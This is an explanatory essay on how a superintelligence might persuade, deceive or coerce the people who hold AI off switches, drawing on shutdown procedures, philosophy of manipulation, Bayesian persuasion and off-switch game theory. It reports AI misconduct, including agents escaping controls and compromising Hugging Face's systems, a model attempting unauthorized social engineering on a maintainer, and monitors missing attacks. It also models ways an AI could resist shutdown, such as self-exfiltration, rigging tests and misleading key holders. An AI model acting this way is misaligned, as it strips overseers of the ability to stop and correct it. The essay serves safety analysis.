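# Persuasion and manipulation by a superintelligence as a threat to secure communication and coordinated shutdown

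## The off switch, the people who hold it, and the argument in outline

In writing on AI safety, an off switch is any arrangement by which people can stop an AI system, including the procedure for deciding to use it. For a large system, the arrangement consists mostly of people, some of whom have to decide that the system should stop while others carry out the decision. For more than a decade, writers on AI risk have worried that a sufficiently capable AI could persuade or deceive these people, without touching the machinery, until nobody gives the order or nobody follows it. The worry extends to how people communicate in an emergency. Encryption can keep an outsider from reading or forging a message, but the people sending and receiving it may already believe something false.

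The AI in question is usually a superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". These tasks are usually taken to include social ones, such as bargaining or guessing what somebody will believe. The leading AI companies say they aim to build AI that can do anything a human can do. *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives reasons to expect that progress would continue beyond that point. In the board game Go, for instance, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest.

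A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such a system may do its assigned work well for a long time and give its operators no cause for complaint. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would very likely end up with the wrong goals, but the argument in this section does not depend on how likely that is. The question here is whether people could still stop a misaligned superintelligence if one existed.

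### A shutdown in four steps

In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026), Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who contrasts AI with a factory, where one big switch stops every machine. Nitzberg says that for AI, the switch is still more of an aspiration. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) explains that strong systems run across many computers at once, so unplugging any one of them would not stop the system.

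Stopping a superintelligence takes four steps. Somebody must notice the danger, the people with authority must agree that it warrants a stop, their decision must reach the people who can carry it out, and those people must act.

OpenAI's current procedure has all four on a small scale. The company rewrote it after a group of its AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As Scribner describes it, an AI monitor now reads the agents' chain of thought (the running text in which a model works through a problem) and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The responders must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The rule defaults to stopping,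 which seems sensible, but the agents keep running if a person concludes in that time that nothing is wrong. OpenAI's stated goal is a fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, which would not depend on that person's judgement.

Noticing a problem is already hard, and people rely largely on AI systems to do it. Anthropic, another leading developer, tested its monitoring against 40 specially designed simulated attacks. According to Scribner, the monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

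Getting people to agree to a shutdown is a separate difficulty. "The problem is, there are people involved," Nitzberg told Hall, and those people may have to decide before they have all the information. Stopping a system also costs money and helps competitors. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that the incentives would discourage people from using a kill switch even if one were trivial to build. Eran Kahana, a fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks companies have no chance of making a kill switch work unless they set the right policies in advance.

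Once people have decided, the decision may have to travel a long way. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, set out a ladder of six responses to an AI that has escaped control:

| Response | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm deploying the system |
| Disconnect voluntarily, revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider |
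| Shut down the model | Developer |
| Shut down the facility | Data center operator |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, firms that host servers |
| Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government |

Responses further down the table require more strangers to believe the warning. If private firms do not act on their own, the realistic route in the United States is through the courts, so a judge has to believe it too. Acting on the warning, the last step, can be easy. Vermeer describes a local cutoff as probably trivial (somebody unplugs a cable) and a global one as almost impossible. Nitzberg suggests making data-center chips stop working unless they receive a message from the authorities every minute, though people would still have to decide when to withhold the message.

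Colgan and colleagues list four ways in which the earlier responses could fail and leave only the power grid. The developer might be unwilling to act, the developer might be unable to act, the AI might have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people might not agree quickly enough that the system had crossed the line. The white paper is mostly about electricity and law, but it adds that a capable system could bring these failures about by "persuading, deceiving, or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown". On that view, a hostile system would try to make these failures happen together, so several at once would not be bad luck.

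### The proposal: many switches and secure rooms

The argument attacks a plan from the online discussion of AI risk that tries to strengthen the human side of all this. The plan starts with a scenario in which a leading AI company sets its newest model to automating the company's own research. In tests, the model has recognized deception as a possible means to its goals and has apparently preferred honesty. Partway through the research, it concludes that continuing is not in its interest and starts secretly copying itself across the internet. It flees rather than building a stronger successor because it has no safe way to ensure that a successor would share its goals. The developers find out, and several alarmed employees tell the public. The opponent is therefore an escaped system of roughly human ability that people know about.

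The plan's first element is a set of kill switches. One might put a hard limit on how many rounds of perceiving and acting an agent can go through before a human steps in. Another would trip automatically when a process used too much computing power. Others would let people shut down internal networks or whole data centers remotely. The plan's distinctive idea is to give the remote switches to many parties: developers, company executives, board members and several political leaders.

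A key holder is a person whose consent or action counts towards using the off switch, and the threshold is the number of key holders who must act for it to work, written as k of n. The proposal sets the threshold at 1 of n, so any one key holder could stop a company's AI research and services. The switch would matter well before an emergency, because a board member or minister with a credible safety concern could threaten to use it until the company dealt with the concern. Knowing this, the company would take fewer risks to begin with. The same could apply between rival states, with the United States holding a switch for China's leading laboratories and China holding one for America's. An international agency would verify the arrangement, and regular tests would show that the switches work. The arrangement is modelled on nuclear deterrence, which the proposal describes as having been good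 enough so far, despite close calls.

The second element is secure communication. A rogue AI that could break into phones and cameras would know what people were planning and could concentrate on thinking several moves ahead. The proposal compares this to a chess game in which one player sees the whole board and the other sees only their own pieces and the enemy's pawns. To limit what the AI can see as well, decision-makers would meet in government rooms built to protect secrets from eavesdropping. If the AI cannot observe the planning, it has to prepare for many possibilities at once.

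The proposal's author recommends the first element, the off switch, for use against an opponent less capable than a superintelligence, and grants that there is good reason to think a superintelligence could keep people from pressing it. The author also notes that people who are easily deceived by human fraudsters would probably be easily deceived by AI agents. The argument below therefore applies to a more ambitious plan than the author's, one that relies on the same switches and rooms against a superintelligence.

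Plenty of people seem to hold the more ambitious view, or something close to it. Scribner quotes President Trump saying of AI that we "always have something to stop them". The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress from the summer of 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Hall reports that it was still in committee as of mid-September.

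### Where the worry comes from

The idea that an AI might get around controls by manipulating people predates today's chatbots. In the early 2000s, informal role-playing experiments tested whether a person playing an AI could talk a single gatekeeper into releasing it. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) considered an AI that its makers confine and allow only to answer questions. Armstrong judged this design safer than an AI free to act, but not especially safe, because the people asking the questions would still be open to social engineering (tricking a person to get past a security measure) or might come to depend on the answers.

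In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this ability "social manipulation". He listed it, along with hacking and technological research, as one of several "cognitive superpowers" that would each give an AI a strategic advantage. An AI could use it to win human support, including the support of the people responsible for keeping it contained.

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, recaps Bostrom's list and then argues that the danger does not depend on it. AIs of merely human ability could be enough if several hundred million of them worked together, a number Karnofsky derives from the computing power a developer would have left over after training the first one. An appendix addresses the objection that people could switch off the servers. The AIs might recruit human allies to rent property and machines for them, using manipulation, deception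 or threats, but also promises they meant to keep, so some of this influence would involve no lying. Karnofsky also argues that people could attack the few places where most of the servers stood if it became obvious to everyone that the AIs were trying to defeat humanity, so much would depend on whether the threat stayed ambiguous.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has done most to bring the point to a wide audience. He told *60 Minutes* in 2023 that AI systems would escape being switched off because they "will be able to manipulate people" (Fortune, 2023). In a speech in Shanghai in July 2025, he compared humans facing such systems to three-year-olds facing adults (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). That October, the comedian Jon Stewart asked him whether anyone should fear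 something that people could destroy by unplugging it. Hinton answered that an AI much smarter than people would be much better than any person at persuasion, and so could convince "the guy who's in charge of unplugging it" that this would be a very bad idea (*One more interview with Geoffrey Hinton*). Hastings-Woodhouse (2024), in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, had described the same possibility, that an AI could simply convince its overseers to leave it on.

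Hinton's example involves one person. The proposal for many key holders looks like a natural reply, since one person is presumably easier to persuade than thirty. The current form of the argument is partly an attempt to answer that reply.

It also belongs to a time when AI systems talk to a large share of humanity. Armstrong's confined AI had a handful of questioners, whereas ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, according to figures from OpenAI's Adam Fry in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). That was 200 million more than two months before, and 250 million people a week were using the voice mode. The total probably overstates the number of people somewhat, because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out. But it covers only one product. Google's AI summaries in search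 results alone reached more than 2 billion users a month by late 2025, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. These figures measure contact rather than influence, but the future key holders, and the colleagues and relatives they trust, are very likely among these users.

### The argument

In numbered form, the argument runs:

1. A misaligned superintelligence has reason to prevent its own shutdown, and working on people is one way to do so.
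2. It could influence the relevant people well enough to succeed.
3. Secure channels do not keep that influence out.
4. A shutdown needs enough people to share a belief, that the system must stop, and to act on it together.
5. So people cannot count on being able to coordinate a shutdown.

Premise 1 rests on a general point about goals, which Hastings-Woodhouse illustrates with a thought experiment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot ordered to fetch coffee disables its own off switch because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. It needs neither consciousness nor a fear of death to do this. The premise adds only that people are part of the off switch, so changing their minds is another way to disable it.

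Premise 2 uses "influence" broadly, to cover honest persuasion and deception as well as manipulation, whose exact definition philosophers dispute. What counts as "well enough" depends on the shutdown procedure. If a few hours of sincere doubt would be enough for the AI to avoid shutdown, nobody has to become devoted to it.

Premise 3 applies even if the encryption works and the room has no microphones. People can have a perfectly secure channel, one that outsiders cannot read, alter or forge. The premise is about the endpoints, meaning the device and the person at either end. Someone who reached a false conclusion last week still believes it when they enter the room, and the channel then delivers it to everyone else, accurately and with proof of who sent it.

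The number of people who count as "enough" in premise 4 varies a great deal. For one company's data centers under a 1-of-n rule, it might be a single key holder, plus whoever keeps the equipment working. If copies of the system are running in many places, it includes the holders of many different switches and most of the people in the table above, some of whom have never met and have no particular reason to trust each other.

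The conclusion is only that people should not rely on a coordinated shutdown when they decide whether to build the system. Whether a shutdown would fail, and how likely that is, remains open, and someone who accepts the conclusion could still want every switch and secure room in the proposal.

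## What counts as persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

A key holder might leave a dangerous system running because of a lie, a threat, steady flattery or a good argument. These call for different protections. Checking facts can expose a lie, for example, but doesn't help against an argument whose facts are all correct. So whether a superintelligence could influence people well enough to avoid shutdown depends partly on which kinds of influence one counts.

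*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines "persuasion" as any influence meant to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion openly uses facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. Deception is manipulation in which the influencer deliberately causes a false belief.

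Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, so manipulation is a different activity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws a similar line between manipulation and rational persuasion, but also covers influence that some would consider neutral or beneficial. The broad usage suits the off-switch problem better, since a good argument can also convince people to keep a system running.

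Coercion usually falls outside persuasion. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adopts the philosopher Allen Wood's definition, on which coercion leaves a person only one acceptable choice. Coercion leaves the victim's judgement intact, and someone who gives in to a credible threat has often reasoned correctly. A key holder under threat could understand exactly how dangerous the system is and still refuse to act.

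Carroll and colleagues separate persuasion, coercion and manipulation by whether people are aware of the influence. Influence that people know about can be persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it, and is coercion if they do not. Only hidden influence can be manipulation. Some everyday cases do not fit this scheme.

### Three accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) illustrates those cases with Irving, who has failed to convince Tonya by giving her reasons and does not want to use force. He might charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag her or threaten to sulk. Most people would call all of these manipulation, although nagging is done openly. Philosophers have mostly tried to define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, but each definition has trouble accounting for some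 of Irving's tactics.

Taken literally, "bypassing reason" fits hypnosis and subliminal advertising as films portray them, but none of Irving's tactics, because Tonya still deliberates. In a milder version, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an experiment on whether a warning display can protect chatbot users, uses a similar definition, under which an AI manipulates someone when it covertly steers them toward an objective hidden from them. These definitions cover misdirection but not a teenager nagging a parent for a phone, since the parent knows what is going on. Widening the definition to every non-rational influence would make it too broad, because it would then include shocking pictures of what smoking does and dressing up for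 a job interview.

Trickery accounts extend the idea of deception to say that a manipulator puts the target into a faulty mental state, which may be a false belief, excessive guilt, or a fixation on something that hardly matters to the choice. The model example is Shakespeare's Iago, who makes Othello jealous without grounds. Philosophers disagree about what makes the state faulty. Claudia Mills describes manipulators who know that the reasons they offer are bad, whereas Jason Hanna asks whether the reasons are in fact bad. Neither version explains how nagging and peer pressure could be manipulative, since they seem to need no trick.

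Pressure accounts place manipulation between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. In one example, a physician makes it clear that they would be upset if a patient refused a drug, and the patient, still unconvinced, takes it for the sake of the relationship. Few philosophers think all manipulation works this way.

Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers the examples but doesn't explain what they have in common. Robert Noggle argues that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work and treats manipulation as a matter of degree, with many typical features and no essential one. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that made people complain of manipulation and asking whether that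 feature is a problem, which is probably the most useful advice in practice. For an off switch, the troubling feature is that people fail to stop a system they have good reason to stop. An influence can have that effect without being manipulation on any of these accounts.

### Influence that nobody intended

An AI system's intentions are less clear than a human's, and it may not have any. Carroll and colleagues therefore break manipulation down into incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and look for ways to measure each.

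A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues formalize this with causal influence diagrams, whose arrows run from a system's decisions, through the things those decisions affect, to its reward. If a path to the reward runs through somebody's beliefs or behavior, the system has an incentive to change them. For example, a social media recommender rewarded for clicks can get more clicks later by changing the user's preferences. The incentive alone doesn't show that a system will influence people, because a poorly trained system may never act on it.

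A system has intent, in their sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves an objective. This requires no view on whether it has a mind. A stricter version by Henry Ashton, a member of the team, has four conditions: the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. Checking what a system foresaw requires knowing how it models the world, which is hard to determine from a neural network, but its behavior can sometimes suggest intent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one such incident in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). A model set to solve a cybersecurity challenge tried, without authorization, to use social engineering on the maintainer of an open-source project to get them to accept malicious code. Persuading the maintainer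 was a step towards solving the challenge, so the attempt looks a good deal like intent, whatever the developers had in mind.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, but it is not obvious what the person must be unaware of. Users may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is there.

Harm is even harder to assess, because one has to compare the person with how they would have changed anyway and then judge which changes are bad. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish "process harm", which manipulation always does by subverting the person's reasoning, from "outcome harm", which it does only if it leads to beliefs or actions against the person's own interests. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, they found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently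 predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behavior. An evaluator who counts such cues could therefore misjudge how effective a system is. Their notion of outcome harm is also too narrow for shutdown decisions, because it covers only the person being manipulated, and most of the people a dangerous system would hurt do not control the off switch.

Some influence is unplanned. Developers train language models partly on human approval, and Carroll and colleagues point out that, without constraints, this gives a model an incentive to win approval by any means, such as sounding authoritative when it is wrong. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that trickery accounts don't fit such cases well because they depend on the trickster's intentions, and that unintended manipulation may be a greater threat than people deliberately using AI to manipulate. One could drop the requirement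 of intent, or keep it and deny that the AI manipulates anyone. Michael Klenk's view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, seems to handle the problem better. Klenk holds that influence is manipulative when the influencer disregards whether it reveals real reasons to the target. That describes trained flattery rather well, since training on approval rewards praise that pleases the rater, whether or not it is accurate.

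In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) avoids the dispute by treating persuasion as a loose family of abilities. It includes lies, pressure, misleading truths, and attempts to change people's emotions, identity, attention or expectations of what others will do. Linch also counts "metastrategic" persuasion, in which the process that produced the system has shaped its influence, even if the system itself isn't plotting anything. An example is flattery that a model learned in training. Linch excludes only unskilled coercion, such as a robot pointing a gun at someone, and unskilled financial inducement.

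This breadth suits the off-switch problem, where it hardly matters whether a system planned to make its operators trust it too much. But nobody can measure all these forms of influence at once. Claims that AI is superhuman at persuasion, when they are based on short text conversations, cover only a small part of the range.

Deception raises the same difficulty. Most definitions require an intention to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, emphasizes function instead, so a system deceives when it induces false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit it. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, drops motive because a transcript does not reveal it. Its auditors look for cases where the system commits itself to a claim that contradicts or goes beyond the facts in their reference material. This makes deception measurable, but it also counts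 some honest errors as deception. A false safety report misinforms an operator whether or not the error is honest. However, honest errors should be scattered in time, whereas a system that lies to stay on would do so exactly when somebody is thinking of stopping it.

### Sincere pleas and self-fulfilling predictions

Suppose an AI sincerely asks its operator to leave it on, meaning that the request matches the goals the system actually acts on. It has not deceived anyone. On the hidden-influence account, it has not manipulated anyone either, because its purpose is open. On the pressure account, whether it has manipulated the operator depends on how often it asks and how bad the operator feels about refusing.

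Trickery accounts disagree about this case. If the system has no interests that a shutdown would harm, the operator's sympathy is misplaced, and the plea may count as manipulation by Hanna's standard. It does not count by Mills's standard, because the system is not offering a reason it knows to be bad. Whether AI systems have such interests is an open question, so careful observers of the same conversation could disagree about whether it involved manipulation. They could still agree that the plea is no evidence of safety, since a dangerous system might plead just as sincerely.

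Predictions about other people are harder to classify, because they can come true by being believed. If five people hold keys, three of them must act, and a system privately tells each that the others will not, each may conclude that acting is pointless, and then nobody acts. An auditor who later checks the predictions will find that they came true. Linch explicitly includes this kind of influence, with the example of convincing each general that all the others support a coup.

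A system can also block people without changing their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case of Joel Rudinow's in which a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is suicidal, and the officer requests his admission. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him anyway. Similarly, if shutdown requires four of five key holders, a system that deceives two of them can block the other three, who know the truth but cannot act on it. Mills would prefer not to call this manipulation of the three, since it changes their situation without affecting their minds. Training key holders to spot deception would not help those three much.

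### True facts, selected

A system might tell its operator only true things but choose which ones to tell. Carroll and colleagues accept that manipulation can work through true statements, and give the example of someone who wants to keep a person off a plane and mentions real recent crashes. Linch includes misleading truths too. An audit that checks each claim against the record could easily miss the problem if the system leaves the operator to draw the false conclusion.

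*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that knowing about the selection and allowing for it is not always enough to protect even a perfectly rational person. In its example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to run. The judge knows how and why the prosecutor chose it, and knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty, but still convicts 60% of them. The example works with the same numbers when an operator is deciding whether to switch off an AI.

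Say an operator thinks a system is safe with probability 0.3, and leaves it on only if that probability reaches 0.5. With no further information, the operator switches it off. Now a test becomes available, and somebody has designed it in the system's favor. It gives the result "all clear" whenever the system is safe, and also 3/7 of the time when the system is dangerous. Out of 100 such systems, 30 are safe and all of them pass. Of the 70 dangerous ones, 30 pass as well. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a system is safe once it has passed is

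0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

That is just enough, so the operator leaves the system on in 60 cases out of 100. (At exactly 0.5 the operator is indifferent, and the model assumes that ties go the system's way. A very slightly stricter test would remove the tie.)

| Test | Left on | Dangerous and left on | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Perfect | 30% | 0% | 100% |
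| Designed in the system's favor | 60% | 30% | 70% |

The operator never holds a false belief, since half of the systems that pass really are safe. Bayes's rule only requires that the operator's beliefs after the test average out to the belief before it (here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). Within that limit the designer can spread the beliefs in any way, and does best by making a pass just convincing enough to change the operator's decision. The last column shows that the operator makes the right decision 70% of the time with or without the test.

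Both the operator's threshold and the default matter to people who set shutdown rules. If the operator requires a probability t that the system is safe before leaving it on, the designer can get it left on in at most 0.3/t of cases. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the share left on from 60% to about 33%, and the share that is dangerous and left on from 30% to about 3%. If the operator had initially put the probability of safety at 0.6, with t at 0.5, the system would already be on and would do best without a test.

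All this assumes that the sender is bound to the design of the test, so that the operator knows the design and nobody can alter the result afterwards. This is a strong assumption, which Kamenica and Gentzkow discuss at length. Registered drug trials come close to meeting it, but a superintelligence with access to its own evaluation may be able to alter the result. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a sender who is only partly bound. With some probability the announced procedure produces the report, and otherwise the sender writes what it likes. In the off-switch example, suppose the test is perfect but the system can overwrite the result with "all clear". If the chance of that is above 3/7, an operator who knows the chance should switch the system off whatever the report says. This protects the operator, but it means that even a perfect test has no effect on the decision.

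Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who is not bound never gains more from communication than one who is. So 60% is a ceiling if the operator is rational, starts from the same prior belief as the sender and gets nothing from the system except information. Real operators may do worse, for instance because they do not know about tests that the system ran but did not mention. The economist Tadepalli, in *Bayesian persuasion*, applies the model to persuasive AI and doubts that anyone could list the possible states of the world in most real cases. "Safe" and "dangerous", for example, are crude labels for a system that might be safe only this month, or only for some people. The model is still useful as a proof that catching every lie would not be enough.

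### Deals that really benefit the operator

The 60% ceiling also assumes that the system cannot change what the operator stands to gain. If a right decision is worth 1 to the operator and a wrong one 0, and the system has a 0.3 probability of being safe, switching it off is worth 0.7 and leaving it on is worth 0.3. If the system offers a side benefit worth 0.4 for leaving it on, the two options are equal. With any larger benefit, the operator leaves it on every time, without any test. Openly offering a real benefit is not deception or, on most accounts, manipulation.

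Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to show them that it is in their interests, and thinks most persuasion works roughly this way. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both itself and the other person, so honest appeals to self-interest set a lower bound on how persuasive it could be. Manipulation and deception could only make it more persuasive. Binder expects the lower bound alone to be well above human level for a sufficiently intelligent system.

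The comparison is with a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell shares and earns a little on each transaction because both sides find it convenient. Binder's human example is Lyndon Johnson as Democratic leader in the US Senate, a post with almost no formal authority. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as potential trades, found exchanges that gave senators committees they preferred, and gained influence in return, even though many senators disliked and distrusted him. An AI that knew the wishes of far more people could presumably find far more trades, and each completed trade would give it information and access for the next.

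This is convincing as a claim about acquiring power, and it does not require anyone to be gullible. It is less convincing as a claim about avoiding shutdown. An honest case for a deal has to be true, and hardly any deal is in the operator's interest if leaving the system on will probably get the operator killed. The system would have to hide that danger, which would make its appeal dishonest. So the lower bound is highest when the danger is still remote or falls mainly on other people, and it drops as the danger to the operator becomes obvious. Johnson's career suggests that trust matters less than one might expect, because people can accept a benefit from someone they distrust if they receive it in advance.

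Binder would probably answer that each deal is harmless on its own. A person who refuses gives up the whole benefit and does almost nothing to stop everybody else from accepting, so a series of sensible trades can leave an AI with more power than anyone wanted it to have. How far this applies to an off switch depends on how many key holders it takes to stop the system. If any one of thirty can do it, a single refusal keeps shutdown possible, so the AI needs a good enough deal with all thirty. If twenty must act together, one person's refusal changes little, and eleven deals are enough to prevent a shutdown.

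An AI also has to get people to engage with it before it can persuade or bargain with them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) observes that AIs can win debates in studies but "can't make you listen", and sees little evidence so far that they are as persuasive outside them. An AI that solves people's problems has less trouble getting their attention, since they come to it. Binder allows that competing AIs might offer people better terms, or that a "guardian-angel AI" might negotiate for them, but suspects that small advantages would compound until one system took most of the gains.

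## Why a system might influence its operators instead of resisting them

A system could obey every shutdown order and still run for years if nobody gives one. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley therefore requires a safe agent to shut down when somebody presses the shutdown button, and also not to try to prevent or cause the press. Thornley's list of ways to prevent it includes promises and threats, which influence the person who would press the button.

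Premise 1 of the argument covers why a system might try to prevent its shutdown and why it might do so by influencing people. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied the first question in some detail. There is less theory about the second, but experiments on recent models now offer some evidence on both.

### Why most goals favor staying on

Like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, a system with almost any other goal does better by staying on. Thornley formalizes this with an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. If the agent prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, it will try to prevent the pressing, provided its preferences meet a few conditions that look harmless. One condition, as Thorstad explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), is that the agent cares only about outcomes and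 does not object to interfering with the button in itself. An agent with a trained aversion to manipulating people would not meet this condition, so the theorem does not rule out a safe agent. Thornley also proves that a more patient agent will sacrifice more now to control the button later. This is a problem because patience helps make an agent useful for long projects.

Only a very particular reward function would make an agent favor shutdown, because shutdown closes off every other option, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains. For example, if an agent can end up in any of 100 states, one of which is shutdown, and each state gets a random reward, shutdown will have the highest reward in about one case out of 100. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proved a far more general result of this kind, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To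 Seek Power* (2022) extended it from perfect optimizers to many other ways of making decisions.

Developers do not pick goals at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses an objection by the philosopher Gallow that random desires would only bias an agent towards such choices, not guarantee them. It also concedes that an incentive of unknown size is not enough to predict behaviour. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the instrumental argument but doubts that it predicts much unless one knows the agent's goals. Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, and a superintelligence could well be one.

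Thorstad objects that a real system would probably have many goals at once. Some of them, such as respect for what people want, could outweigh the value of staying on, and a catastrophe would badly set back many of them. The assumption in Premise 1 that the system is misaligned answers only part of this objection, because a system could have goals that its developers would reject and still care enough about people to accept a shutdown.

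*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) uses a simple model to calculate a system's incentive to remove its off switch. The system earns 1 unit of reward per round, has a 1% chance per round of being shut down by people, and values each round's reward at 99% of the previous round's. Staying under human control is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 units. Spending one round on permanently removing the switch is worth 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99 units, minus any penalty for the attempt, so the system gains by removing the switch if the penalty is below about 49 units. If it valued each round's reward at only 90% of the previous round's, staying under control would be worth 9.2 units and removing the switch 9.0, so it would leave the switch alone even if there were no penalty.

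### The off-switch game

A system might also have a reason to keep its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action on behalf of a human. The robot's goal is to do what the human wants, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

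Say the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot's options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for a rational human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a rational human to decide whether to block its action, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps because the human knows which it is and blocks the action only if it is bad.

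The gain shrinks if the human makes mistakes. With a probability e of choosing wrongly in either case, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e, which falls to zero when e is about 43%. Above that error rate, this particular robot does best to switch itself off. A more confident robot has less patience with human error, and its alternative to waiting is to go ahead without permission:

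| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by letting a human switch it off, and it loses something if that human can err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. In their model, the human errs mostly when little is at stake, so the errors do less harm than they would at a fixed rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and errors and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

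Developers cannot solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible about what the human wants, because it would then be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot has other ways to learn what the human wants, it might disable the switch, gather the information, and only then decide whether to act.

In the game, a robot can also have a reason not to manipulate the human. If the robot in the first row talked the human into approving everything, waiting would be worth −2, the same as acting at once. The human's judgement is useful to the robot only while it is independent, so a robot of this kind would have an incentive to preserve that independence.

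A misaligned system has no such reason, because it doesn't share the human's payoff. Suppose an action is worth 10 to the system whatever people think of it, and the operator will block it with probability 0.4. Waiting is then worth 6, and lowering the chance of a block by ten percentage points adds 1. The gain is the same whether the system lowers that chance by cutting a wire or by persuading the operator.

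### When the system knows more than the operator

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep the shared goals and the rational human. In their example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. The code suits either the old or the new version of an operating system, and only the assistant knows which. Only the human knows which version the computer runs. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both parties:

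| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human does best to refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. So under the best plan, the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time, even though it has exactly the same goals as the human.

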